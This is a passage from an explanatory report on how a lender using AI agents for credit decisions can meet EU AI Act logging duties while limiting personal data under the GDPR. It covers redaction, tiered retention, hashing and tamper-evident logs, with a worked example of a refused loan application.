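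The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which promotes open standards for agents, stays closer to the text of Article 12. It recommends recording what an agent requested, what actually happened, and which model and policy version were active. It warns that following an open specification does not prove legal compliance, and *Agentic process evidence* gives a similar warning about its own format. AAIF's advice focuses on tools, so a lender that followed it mechanically might still fail to log the income agent's message to the scoring agent.

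Vendors of logging tools have a reason to read the law broadly. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a European Commission forum post by the developer of a tool that signs records of agents' actions, argues that Article 12 really calls for records that a stranger can verify. The Act's wording does not require this, as the post acknowledges. The post's technique of numbering entries is still useful because it reveals when somebody has removed one.

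### Personal data in the log

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is the main legal reason to log less. Under Article 5, firms may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, though the article doesn't set a number of days.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. A legal duty to log is a ground for holding the data, and the right to erasure does not apply to data that a firm needs to meet such a duty. But this ground covers only what the duty requires. Article 12's purposes could justify keeping the "irregular" mark and the two low salaries that led to it, but would hardly justify copying twelve bank statements into the log, since the statements might show that the applicant pays a clinic or a trade union.

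The lender cannot cite Article 12 as a duty until 2 December 2027, and a firm with an exempt older system may not be able to cite it even then. Unless another law required the log, the lender would need a different ground for keeping it, such as a legitimate interest in finding errors and defending claims, which it would have to weigh against the applicant's interests.

Agents make it easy to log too much data. Each agent may receive the previous agent's material in its prompt, so a log of every prompt can contain the same personal detail, such as a salary, several times. Microsoft warns that recording both the agent and its model stores prompts and replies twice. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that the resulting log contains the data it is supposed to protect.

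Deleting data takes more than setting an expiry date. If an engineer saves the refused application as a test case in LangSmith or Langfuse, that copy remains after the original trace expires. LangChain lets customers delete traces that share a label, so a lender that labels every trace with its application number can delete all the traces for one application together, but it has to delete the test cases separately.

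### Trade secrets, theft and lawsuits

When a supplier runs the income agent, part of the record belongs to the supplier, which may not want to share it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. Here that would be the lender, which can do this only if the supplier shares its entries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists how to match logs across organisations as an open problem in the field.

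However, a supplier cannot rely on secrecy in every dispute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a refused mobile-phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm claiming trade secrecy over an automated credit assessment must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court handling the dispute. That authority or court then weighs the competing interests.

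Logging full messages also raises the risk of theft, because it puts every applicant's financial details in one place, often in a tool that engineers open every day to look for faults. An attacker who got into that tool could steal those details without breaking into the loan files.

A stored message can also become evidence against the firm. If the income agent had written "applicant seems unreliable", the applicant's lawyer would want to see it. Some firms may conclude that keeping fewer logs is safer, but in a discrimination case it can be riskier. Under EU law on equal treatment of men and women in access to services, once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the firm must prove that there was none. A lender with no record of why it refused the claimant would find that difficult. A court may also penalise a firm that deletes relevant records after someone has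 brought a claim.

### Keeping less and still explaining a refusal

A lender can store much less personal data and still explain most refusals, but each way of reducing the data removes something an investigator might need.

Redaction means removing or replacing sensitive details. Suppose the income agent wrote, "Ms Novak was on parental leave in March and April; treat as irregular." Software could replace the name with a code and lose nothing important. If it also removed the reference to parental leave as sensitive family information, the log would lose the best evidence of discrimination. The lender therefore needs to use its own risk assessment when choosing what to redact. It should also redact the message before the system logs it, because removing part of an entry later could breach the duty to keep logs for six months.

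Redaction works only on text. In a latent channel, no particular numbers in the cache hold the applicant's name, so the lender can't remove it and would have to protect or delete the whole cache.

With tiered retention, the lender keeps different parts of the record for different periods. It might keep times, versions, scores and coded findings for five years, and full messages for seven months, a margin above the legal minimum. Storing content separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, makes this easier because each store can have its own expiry date and readers. The lender should also suspend deletion for a case as soon as a complaint arrives.

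Hashing lets the lender keep a fingerprint of a message while another party keeps the message itself. For example, an outside supplier could store its detailed income report and send the lender the hash. If the supplier later produced the report, the lender could check whether anyone had changed it. If the supplier had deleted the report, the lender could not learn from the hash why the income was irregular.

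A plain hash can also reveal too much. Suppose every message contains an average salary, given as a whole number from 1 to 10,000, and either "regular" or "irregular". There are only 20,000 possible messages, so an attacker could hash them all in under a second and find the match. Adding a long random number to each message before hashing prevents this, provided the lender stores that number securely elsewhere. The hash may still be personal data for the lender, because the lender can link it to an applicant.

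Storing only hashes and identifiers in a tamper-evident log's chain also lets the lender delete a message from the separate store without breaking the chain. If the chain contained the messages themselves, deleting one would make it impossible to recheck its hash.

| Method | What the lender can still show | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | The finding and most of its basis | Any removed detail that turns out to matter |
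| Shorter retention for messages | Everything at first, then the coded findings | Unexpected remarks, once the messages expire |
| Hash only, with the message at the supplier | That a report the supplier produces is the original | The content, if the supplier deletes or withholds it |
| No message content at all | Which agents ran, when and in which versions | The reason for the refusal |

The lender could combine these methods for the refused applicant. Its long-term record would contain "income: irregular", "deduction: 40", the score of 581, the minimum of 600, each agent's version and a hash of each message. The lender would keep the redacted messages in a separate encrypted store and leave the bank statements in the loan file, where it needs them anyway.

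If she complained after three weeks, the lender could read everything its agents had told each other, apart from the redacted details. If she first complained after nine months, the codes would still explain the 40 points, but any unexpected remark in the messages would be lost. To reduce that risk, the lender could have a person review a sample of messages each month before they expire and add a new code whenever a remark affected a score.

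A bank may have less freedom to set short retention periods, since national rules on financial documentation may require it to keep these logs for years. The bank then has more reason to decide what to leave out before the system writes an entry, because it may not be able to delete the entry later.
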